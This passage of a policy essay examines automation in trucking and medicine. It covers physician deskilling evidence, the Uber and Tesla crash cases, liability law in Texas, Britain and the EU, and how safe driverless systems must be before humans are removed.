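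Phasing in automated trucks would also help, though perhaps not yet. If International builds 1,000 trucks a year for Aurora, those trucks would displace about 2,300 drivers each year, under 1% of Viscelli's 294,000. Retirements alone could probably offset that. At 10,000 trucks a year, the share would be about 8%, and a limit on annual growth would start to matter. Either policy would let regulators judge the observer purely on safety.

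### Deskilling and the Polish colonoscopies

Doctors who keep their jobs may still get worse at some tasks because a machine now does them or helps with them. This is called deskilling, and it is one of the problems Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish clinics. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspected growths on the live video. After that, the date of the appointment determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared the three months before the installation with the three months after, measuring how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

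| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the software | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Douglas Corley and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, found that each extra percentage point of detection was associated with a 3% lower risk of a later cancer. On that basis, the drop, if real, would raise the risk by about 20%.

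But the study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed too. Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies at the clinics rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of equal length. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas, whether or not they have used AI.

The last row of the table also casts doubt on deskilling as the whole explanation. Randomized trials have generally found that such software increases detection, but here doctors using it found fewer adenomas than they had without it a few months earlier. Either they lost so much skill in three months that the software couldn't make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed. The second explanation seems more likely, especially since the doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the software and so were still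 getting regular practice.

The doctors may instead have come to expect the software to draw a box around each growth, and so searched less actively when no boxes appeared. That would be bad for those patients, but it should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A better experiment would randomly assign some clinics to get the software and others to wait, then compare how doctors in both groups performed without it.

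Deskilling is also much more serious when the doctor's job is to catch the software's mistakes, because a less skilled doctor will catch fewer. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, told Knowable Magazine that AI puts radiologists in this role. Deskilling matters less if the software is always available and doctors find more cancers with it than they ever did alone, because patients then gain even if the doctors get worse without it.

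### How beginners would learn

Raja-Elie Abdulnour, Brian Gin and Christy Boscardin warn in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) of "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI from the start and, unlike experienced doctors, never learn to do the work themselves.

Automating easy tasks tends to raise the pay of experts, but beginners become experts by doing easy tasks. A trainee radiologist learns what a normal chest looks like by reading hundreds of normal X-rays, which are the first that software like ChestLink takes over. Truckers have a similar problem. Many start with long-haul truckload carriers, which hire beginners, and move to local jobs once they have some experience. If the highway work disappears, new drivers will have to start with city streets and loading docks, where the driving is harder.

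Robotic surgery was an early example of technology reducing trainees' hands-on practice. In *Shadow Learning*, Matthew Beane (2019) observed that a trainee in a traditional operation has to help because the surgeon needs another pair of hands. With a robot, one surgeon can control the instruments alone, and many trainees mostly watched. Those who became good often did so by practicing in ways their hospitals did not officially approve.

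Automating mammography could leave doctors with too few scans to read. American doctors must read 960 mammograms every two years to stay qualified. A clinic with 4,800 scans a year, each read by one doctor, has enough to keep ten doctors qualified. If software handled 90% of them without a doctor, the remaining 480 would be enough for one. Those 480 would also be the difficult scans, so a beginner would see few ordinary ones to compare them with.

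Old scans could replace much of this practice. Hospitals have millions of them and know which patients later turned out to have cancer, so a trainee could find out at once whether an answer was right. Spending three minutes on each of 5,000 scans would take a trainee 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work. Practicing doctors could read a smaller number each year without the software, to show that they can still find what it misses.

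The harder problem is deciding who pays for training. A hospital that trains a radiologist may lose them to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to let others do the training. Trucking companies have the same incentive with new drivers. In American medicine, the federal government already pays for many training positions, and it could require unaided practice as a condition of funding. When regulators approve software on the understanding that doctors will check its doubtful cases, they could also require the software company to contribute to training, since those checks depend on doctors being able to do them.

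## Who is responsible when automation fails

Doctors who check the cases that software flags as doubtful will still miss some of its errors, and patients harmed by those errors will want someone held responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Suppose a pharmacist puts the wrong label on a bottle and a nurse gives the drug to a patient, who collapses. The nurse caused the harm, but the pharmacist deserves the blame because the nurse had a label that looked right. The hospital owes the patient an explanation, since nobody else can trace what happened, and its insurer probably owes the patient money.

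Automation can make it more likely that whoever pays for harm, or is blamed for it, was not at fault. A company may pay for harm that was nobody's fault, and a worker may be blamed for harm that somebody else's design made likely. Settling liability, the legal duty to compensate, doesn't establish who was at fault or ensure that anyone explains what went wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines can do harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. The argument runs as follows:

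1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The operator has it while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A learning machine's behavior depends on what it has learned, sometimes after it left the factory. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict it or read off its rules.
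4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it knows more than its operator, acts too fast, or would cost too much to watch.
5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

So there will be more and more harm for which nobody had enough control to be responsible. One of Matthias's examples is software that looks for lung cancer cells where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. When it tells a healthy person that they have cancer, the programmers have already done the best they could. Software can still be useful when an expert verifies each result. In the MASAI trial, software saved radiologists a lot of work even though one of them still read every scan. Matthias was too quick to dismiss this kind of check on the grounds that nobody would need the machine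 if an expert were available.

The third premise fits trucks and medical software less well than it fits Matthias's elevator, which keeps learning from the traffic in its building. Developers of trucks and medical software mostly release fixed versions, which they can test first. Nobody can predict every answer that even a fixed neural network will give, but the developer can measure how often it is wrong. The maker of a retinal test that misses one patient in eight doesn't know which patients the test will miss, but chooses to sell it knowing that it will miss some.

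Matthias replied to this in a footnote, arguing that a statistical fact is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with responsibility. That is true of blame for one particular error, but statistics help a great deal in judging whether the company should have released the software, because a reasonable decision to release it has to rest on error rates. A company that hid a bad error rate deserves blame for the injuries that followed, even though it foresaw none of them individually.

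If the company disclosed a low error rate, Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame for a particular missed diagnosis. This already happens in ordinary medicine, where a careful surgeon can lose a patient. Matthias also accepted that when a rover on Mars falls into a hole through nobody's fault, society bears the cost. People harmed by an automated system can likewise be compensated even when nobody is to blame.

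Someone can also fill the gap by agreeing to take responsibility. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person could do this in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Companies can similarly agree to accept financial liability. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability for its cars when they drove themselves. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its misdiagnoses.

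Volunteering for blame doesn't seem to make a company blameworthy, just as a parent who offers to go to prison for a child doesn't become guilty of the crime. But a company's promise to accept blame is still useful, because victims know whom to ask for money and an explanation, and the company has a reason to find out how its software fails before anyone gets hurt.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

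On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

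| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg about 350 feet away, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The label switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognized that a collision was imminent and held off braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
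| 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounded, and the software began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The software detected Herzberg early enough to react but failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Each time it relabeled her, it also discarded its record of her movement, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or traveling along the next lane.

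Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If a crash was unavoidable even at the maximum braking the software allowed, the car would not brake hard to soften the impact. Police found that the SUV could decelerate at 0.92 g. If it had braked that hard as soon as the software recognized the danger, and the brakes took a fifth of a second to act, it would have hit Herzberg at about 15 miles an hour, a speed that most pedestrians survive.

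Vasquez could also have prevented the crash. In a test a few nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, a distance the SUV would have taken nearly ten seconds to cover. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez had been looking down for a third of the time the car was moving. Records showed a television show streaming to her phone throughout the trip, though her lawyers said that phone was on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on another.

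The investigators also found that Uber had done little to prevent this. Its self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking when Uber's software was driving. In the fall of 2017, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors seldom checked the video from inside the cars unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. By February 2018, their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, so the company knew that operators did this.

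In the criminal case, by contrast, the prosecutor Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber in a one-page letter that gave no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation. Newsday (2023) reported that the prosecutor in her case told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." The defense replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

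The different kinds of responsibility therefore fell on different people. The software's design, Vasquez's inattention, Uber's management and Herzberg's decision to cross there all helped cause the death, and the NTSB also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Only Vasquez received a criminal punishment. Uber handled compensation by settling with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019). Federal investigators provided the public explanation, but the law bars the use of their report as evidence in a suit for damages.

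### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the title term for what can happen to someone in Vasquez's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person often has the least control over how the system works.

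Elish's clearest example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the plane. Under certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a bad handover can only be the pilot's failure. Similarly, if diagnostic software were approved on condition that a doctor signs every report, any error that reached a patient would count as the doctor's, even if the clinic allowed only 72 seconds for each case.

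Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed rather than the operator, as happened in the 1980s after a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give several patients massive overdoses. Elish suggests this was because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and because investigators had spent months on the causes before the press reported the accidents. Operators are more likely to take the blame when an accident makes the news immediately and they seem to have had a chance to stop it.

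Vasquez only partly fits the idea. Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, she could see the danger by looking up, and it's reasonable to blame someone who watches television while supervising a test car. But it's hard to defend punishing only her. Research on vigilance predicted that a person left alone with a machine that nearly always works would stop paying attention, and Uber could do more about that than Vasquez could. A second operator, regular video checks or a working emergency brake might each have saved Herzberg.

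### Who answers for a driverless truck in Texas

When nobody is in the cab, there is no driver to hold responsible. A 2017 Texas law partly addresses this by treating the owner of an automated driving system (ADS) as the vehicle's operator while the system is driving, wherever the owner is. If a truck runs a red light, the system's owner gets the ticket. That owner is probably Aurora even when a carrier owns the truck, although ownership could be less clear if the carrier buys the hardware and subscribes to the software.

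The law applies this rule "solely" to compliance with traffic and vehicle laws. It doesn't determine who compensates a motorist the truck hits, so ordinary injury law applies, and the victim may have claims against several companies:

- The carrier may have loaded the trailer badly, skipped maintenance or sent the truck out in weather it wasn't approved for.
- The developer may have released software that drives unsafely, or its remote staff may have given bad advice.
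- The truck maker may have supplied faulty brakes or steering.

At present Aurora often hauls the freight itself, so it is both carrier and developer. The roles will separate when it sells subscriptions.

The victim of an ordinary truck crash usually has to prove only that the driver was careless, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work. After a driverless truck crash, the victim may have to prove that the software's design was defective. In Texas, that means showing that a safer alternative design existed, which requires expert witnesses and the developer's internal data. A victim could therefore find it harder to get compensation when a driverless truck causes a crash than when a human driver makes the same mistake.

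William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman have proposed that courts ask whether the software drove as a careful person would have. If it didn't, its manufacturer would be liable as though it had employed a careless driver. Someone hit by a truck that ran a red light would then have to prove only that the truck ran the light.

When several companies share the fault, Texas generally makes each pay its own share. Suppose a crash causes $5 million of harm, and a jury assigns 45% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the carrier and 25% to the truck maker. The carrier owes $1.5 million. If it has only the $750,000 of insurance that federal rules require for ordinary freight and no other assets, the victim loses the other $750,000. But if the jury had assigned the developer more than 50% of the fault, the developer would have owed the victim the full $5 million and had to recover the others'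 shares itself. Contracts between the companies can change who ultimately pays, but they can't reduce what the victim is owed.

### The verdict against Tesla

No jury has yet decided a major case about a driverless truck. The closest guide is *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a car whose driver was supposed to be watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

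Before the trial, the judge threw out claims that Tesla had manufactured the car defectively and negligently misrepresented it, Fortune (2025) reported. The remaining claims were about Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings. The system sounded an alert if McGee stopped paying attention and switched Autopilot off if he ignored it, but he could restore it by putting the car in park and back into drive. He had triggered this shutoff 23 times in three months, once on the day of the crash, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. An expert for the victims said that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, which Tesla called speculation.

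In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It put the total harm at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The driver, McGee, had twice Tesla's share, but Tesla doesn't have to pay it. McGee had already settled with the victims.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla had argued that automakers do not insure the world against reckless drivers. It has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, which could still overturn or reduce the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending.

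Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If "net" means Tesla's own share of the compensation, this limit would lower the punitive award to about $128 million. If the court instead uses the full $129 million in compensation, the limit would not reduce the award, which is already less than three times that amount.

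Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is a weak argument against punishing Tesla, because a company can be recklessly indifferent to a danger and still be less responsible for the crash than the driver. A better question for the appeal is whether Tesla was reckless.

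The verdict shows that a company can't always escape liability by telling a person to pay attention. The flaw punished in that case resembles one that investigators found at Uber, since both companies relied on human attention and did too little when it lapsed. The verdict has little direct bearing on Level 4, where there is no driver to share the fault.

The case also shows how hard it can be to get an explanation. Electrek reported that Tesla told the victims certain crash data did not exist, that an independent researcher then recovered it, and that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations. After a driverless crash, the company's records may be almost the only evidence of why the vehicle acted as it did.

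### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has removed most of the liability from the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving vehicle. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, prosecutors can't charge the person in the driver's seat with offenses such as dangerous driving. That person must still insure the vehicle, keep it roadworthy and take over when prompted. They lose the protection if they don't take over after having enough time to respond. If a truck has no one in the cab, a licensed operator takes on the duties that would otherwise fall to someone inside.

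Regulators can fine the authorized company or withdraw its authorization. Giving regulators false safety information or withholding information they need is also a crime, and senior managers can be found personally guilty. The threat of prosecution therefore falls on the people who know about a fault and can correct it.

A separate law from 2018 covers compensation. If an automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the vehicle's insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the brakes failed. The insurer and the manufacturer, which have lawyers and engineers, can dispute the cause later.

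The 2024 act would not have protected someone like Vasquez, because it covers people only in vehicles that the government has authorized as self-driving, and a test car that relies on a safety driver would not qualify. The full system is not yet in force, and the government plans to introduce it in the second half of 2027.

### The doctor's double bind

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient must show that the doctor gave worse care than a competent doctor would have and that this caused the harm. Using AI doesn't change that test, so a doctor who follows bad advice from software can be liable for not noticing that it was bad. A doctor can also be liable for rejecting good advice, and the software's correct answer will be in the patient's record, where a lawyer can find it.

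In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen concluded that doctors are legally safest when they give standard care, whatever the software advises. That encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up most of the benefit when the AI is better than they are.

Jurors may judge a doctor partly by whether the doctor followed an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard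 dose did not similarly improve participants' judgments of the doctor.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, measured how much more liable radiologists seem when they overrule software. Participants were asked to imagine they were jurors in a case where a radiologist had missed something on a scan. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

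| What the radiologist missed | No AI used | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Radiologists who agreed with software that was also wrong got no statistically significant protection from blame compared with those who used no AI, but participants judged radiologists much more harshly for overruling software that was right. Participants were more lenient in the brain bleed case when the researchers told them how often the software raised false alarms, which suggests that some had assumed its warnings were nearly always correct.

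These participants read short summaries on their own, while real jurors hear experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice cases never reach a jury. But if real jurors react similarly, doctors have a legal reason to defer to software that flags a problem. They would overrule fewer correct findings but also act on more false alarms, and patients who have needless biopsies as a result seldom sue. Courts would give doctors better incentives if they heard the software's false-alarm rate as well as its correct answer.

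Patients can also sue the company that made the software, but American product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The company can also argue that it warned the doctor, who was supposed to pass on the warning or act on it. This defense is much weaker when no doctor is involved.

### What Doctronic's insurance covers

Doctronic's liability changes when doctors stop approving each prescription renewal in advance and start reviewing renewals afterward. A patient harmed by a renewal that a doctor approved can bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor and the company, but after the change, no doctor will have made the decision. Doctronic prepared for this by buying a malpractice policy that covers the AI itself and holds it to the same level of responsibility as a human doctor, according to Politico's *Artificial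 intelligence begins prescribing medications in Utah* (2026).

The agreement with Utah adjusts how the state applies its own rules to the pilot. Patients did not sign it, so it should not stop them from suing. The insurance matters because a start-up might otherwise have too little money to pay a large claim. The promise to meet a doctor's standard also helps, because patients then don't have to argue about whether software can commit malpractice.

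An insurance policy pays only up to its limits, and a single software error can lead to many claims at once. American doctors commonly carry malpractice insurance with limits of $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a faulty update led software to renew a dangerous drug for 50 patients, at $200,000 of harm each, the claims would total $10 million, but a policy with those limits would pay at most $3 million. States that license AI prescribers should base the minimum coverage on the number of patients rather than on the amount a doctor carries.

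Michelle Mello's warning about scope creep applies to the insurance too. An insurer that set its premium for a cautious system with a short list of drugs would face a different risk if the company added riskier drugs or tuned the system to approve more renewals. The insurer could act as a check on such changes if the company needed its agreement to make them. Otherwise, it might dispute the claims that follow.

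Mello has also criticized the way companies pass liability to their customers. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), Mello and Neel Guha pointed out that developers' contracts with hospitals often disclaim responsibility or require the hospital to cover the developer's losses. They advised hospitals to negotiate better terms while developers are still competing for buyers. A large hospital system can do that, but patients who use a direct service like Doctronic's can't, so their protection has to come from the law.

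### The EU's new rules for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. It applies to AI whether the software runs on a device or over the internet, but not to free open-source software developed outside commercial activity. Software already on the market stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

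Liability under the directive is strict, which means the victim doesn't have to prove the company was careless. The victim does have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered harm, and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires.

Several provisions make this easier to prove against a company that has all the data. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the claim is probably right.

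The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, as Matthias's machines do, when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after sale, and it can be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety. It may still have a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict that defense.

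Strict liability applies to defective products, and a product can make a mistake without being defective. If a company discloses that its cancer-detection software finds 95% of cancers, and it does, patients whose cancers it misses may struggle to show that it was defective. They could argue that the software missed a tumor any competent radiologist would have seen, and that the public is entitled to expect better. Courts will have to decide how far average performance excuses an individual error.

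### One missed tumor under three arrangements

Suppose software classifies a chest X-ray as normal when it shows a tumor. The patient's treatment starts a year late, and a court would value the harm at $1 million. The table shows who would probably pay.

| Arrangement | What happened | Who probably pays | When the patient may get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | A radiologist read the X-ray and missed the tumor, and the software's second opinion agreed | The radiologist's or hospital's malpractice insurer | A careful radiologist could also have missed it |
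| Doctor signs off | The software wrote a normal report and a radiologist approved it after 72 seconds | The same insurer, perhaps with a share from the hospital for the workload or from the developer for a defect | The same, unless the patient can prove a defect or an unsafe workload |
| AI decides | The software issued the report by itself | The developer if the software was defective, or the clinic if it used the software outside its operating domain | The software performed as promised and was not defective |

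The software makes the same mistake in all three cases, but liability shifts from the doctor toward the developer as the doctor does less. The doctor who signs off is in the worst position, with nearly as much liability as a doctor who reads the X-ray properly and far less time to avoid a mistake. To use this arrangement fairly, a hospital would have to agree in writing to cover claims against doctors who work at the pace it sets.

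The new EU directive would help the patient most when the AI decides alone, because the patient could more easily get the developer's evidence and prove a defect. It would have less effect on the claim against the doctor, which would still depend on each country's medical law. If the developer accepted liability for every misdiagnosis, as the American Medical Association wants, the patient would be paid even if the software worked as promised.

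### What each rule encourages

Under a fault rule, companies and doctors pay only for harm caused by carelessness. Under strict liability in its fullest form, they would pay for all the harm their errors cause, whether or not anyone could prove a defect. A no-fault fund pays victims from a tax or charge, without a lawsuit. The United States has one for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. New Zealand has covered most accidental injuries this way since 1974.

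These liability rules can lead a clinic to choose the safer way of reading X-rays or the less safe one. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 X-rays show tumors. Radiologists miss ten of them and software misses five. Each miss does $1 million of harm, and under a fault rule patients can prove their case one time in ten.

| Rule | Liability cost per X-ray, radiologists | Liability cost per X-ray, software |
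|---|---|---|
| Fault for both | $10 | $5 |
| Fault for radiologists, strict liability for software | $10 | $50 |
| Strict liability for both | $100 | $50 |

The middle rule makes the safer reader five times as expensive to insure. A clinic might therefore keep its radiologists, who would miss tumors in five more patients. Europe is moving partway toward this rule, since doctors there are still mostly liable only when at fault. Its version is milder because patients must prove a defect.

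Applying strict liability to both would give the clinic the right incentive, because the $50 difference equals the difference in harm. But it would also make ordinary medicine much more expensive and make doctors pay for errors that no careful person could have avoided. Applying the fault rule to both keeps the software cheaper but leaves nine in ten patients without compensation.

Strict liability also gives developers a stronger reason to improve. If an update costing $1 million would halve the software's misses over those 100,000 X-rays, it would prevent $2.5 million of harm. A developer that pays for every miss would save $2.5 million and make the update. One that pays for a tenth of them would save only $250,000, so it might not make the update unless it feared that a court would find it negligent. Courts often won't know that such an update was possible, but strict liability would still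 give the developer a reason to make it.

A no-fault fund would compensate all the patients, and probably much sooner. But if every developer paid the same charge per X-ray, no developer would save money by missing fewer tumors. The fund could fix this by charging more to developers with worse records, as insurers do. That works better for trucks than for diagnosis, because crashes are obvious immediately, while a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

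For driverless trucks, the best choice is probably to hold the developer strictly liable, with an insurer paying the victim first, as in Britain. A motorist can do little to avoid a badly driven truck and can't inspect its software, while the developer can test and fix it. The law should still reduce the payment to a motorist who drove recklessly, so that other people on the road have a reason to take care. In medicine, a fund that covers patients whether a doctor or a machine made the mistake would avoid favoring the less accurate one, as long as the fund based its charges for each on their record of mistakes.

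None of these rules requires a company to explain what happened. Strict liability could make explanations rarer, because a company that has to pay anyway may prefer to settle quickly and keep its records private. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and the public learned how the company's software had failed only because federal investigators could examine the data and publish their findings. Regulators could require the same disclosure for any serious injury involving an autonomous system, including in medicine, where no equivalent of the NTSB investigates each death.

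## How safe a system must be before the person is removed

Before a company removes the driver or the doctor, a regulator has to decide how much harm to accept. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that there is no standard way to define safety, for automated vehicles or for transportation in general. A regulator could still require a system to be as safe as the average worker, as safe as a careful one, or much safer than either, and the choice can change the date of deployment by years.

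### Average, careful or much safer

Matching the average driver's safety is easier than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Someone who never drives drunk is probably safer than average, so a self-driving car that only matched the average could put that person at greater risk.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Crash statistics don't show how often careful drivers crash, so Waymo's engineers simulated one. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), John Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes and replaced one driver in each with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. The simulated driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and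 Waymo's software avoided 75%. The result depends on Waymo's own simulation, but regulators can use the method to compare software with a careful driver.

The next table shows how the safety standard can affect when the driver is removed. It assumes a truck system that now has 3.2 crashes per million miles, twice the average for trucks with human drivers, and that halves its crash rate every two years. Until the system meets the standard, truckers with an average crash rate drive the billion miles a year that it would have taken over.

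| Standard | Crashes allowed per million miles | Years until the system meets it | Extra crashes caused by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as the average trucker | 1.6 | 2 | None |
| As safe as a careful one (half the average rate) | 0.8 | 4 | 890 |
| Much safer (a fifth of the average rate) | 0.32 | 6.6 | 3,740 |

Waiting two years for a system to meet the careful standard gives up relatively little safety, because for most of that time the system would have been only somewhat better than people. The careful standard also leaves room for error. If the true crash rate is twice the regulator's estimate, a system approved at that standard is still no worse than the average trucker, while one approved at the average standard is twice as dangerous. Errors of that size are quite possible, because road mileage is such weak evidence of a new truck's safety.

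The drawback of the strictest standard looks large in this example, but it depends on how fast the system improves. If its crash rate halved every six months, the system would meet the strictest standard only 14 months after the loosest.

In medicine, the average doctor may be the wrong standard for judging software, because some patients would otherwise see nobody. Software that is worse than most doctors could still help those patients, as long as it doesn't also replace the doctors other patients already see.

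### *The Enemy of Good*

The best-known estimate of what waiting costs is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. They modeled American road deaths if automated cars go on sale once they are 10% safer than the average driver, and if regulators hold out for cars that are 75% or 90% safer. Across 500 scenarios, early release always saved more lives in the long run, and usually did in the short run too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

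| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | By 2040 |
| Automated cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND explains that users supply assumptions about how quickly the cars will spread and improve, and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

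Cars that are only 10% safer account for very few of the 1.1 million lives saved. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer did 5% of the driving, they would save about 185 people a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save more than 26,000. One year at that later stage would save as many people as 144 years at the early one, so the argument for early release depends on whether it makes the later stage arrive sooner.

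Kalra and Groves thought early release would improve the software faster, because widespread use would give it more miles to learn from. Waymo's experience suggests that a fairly small fleet can provide enough miles. Its cars built their strong safety record over 56.7 million miles, less than 0.002% of what Americans drive in a year. Early release also speeds up adoption in the model, because buyers take decades to get used to the cars. Faster adoption is a weaker reason to release trucks early, because a carrier that can save money will not wait decades to replace its fleet.

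In all 500 scenarios, the cars are also safer than human drivers when they go on sale. Kalra acknowledged that nobody had an accepted way to tell whether real cars were. If a regulator mistakenly approved cars that were 10% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause 185 more deaths a year if they did 5% of all driving, and far fewer in a fleet of a few hundred. These estimates support releasing automated vehicles early but in small numbers, which is roughly what Texas has allowed with trucks.

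### Backlash and a moving baseline

Kalra also worried that public anger over a crash could halt the industry, and concluded that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. By the same arithmetic, a backlash that delayed widespread use of very safe cars by a year would cancel 144 years of the early benefit.

The closest thing to such a backlash so far affected only one company. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, but Waymo kept growing. The public seems able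 to tell companies apart, though people might be less forgiving if a driverless truck killed a family.

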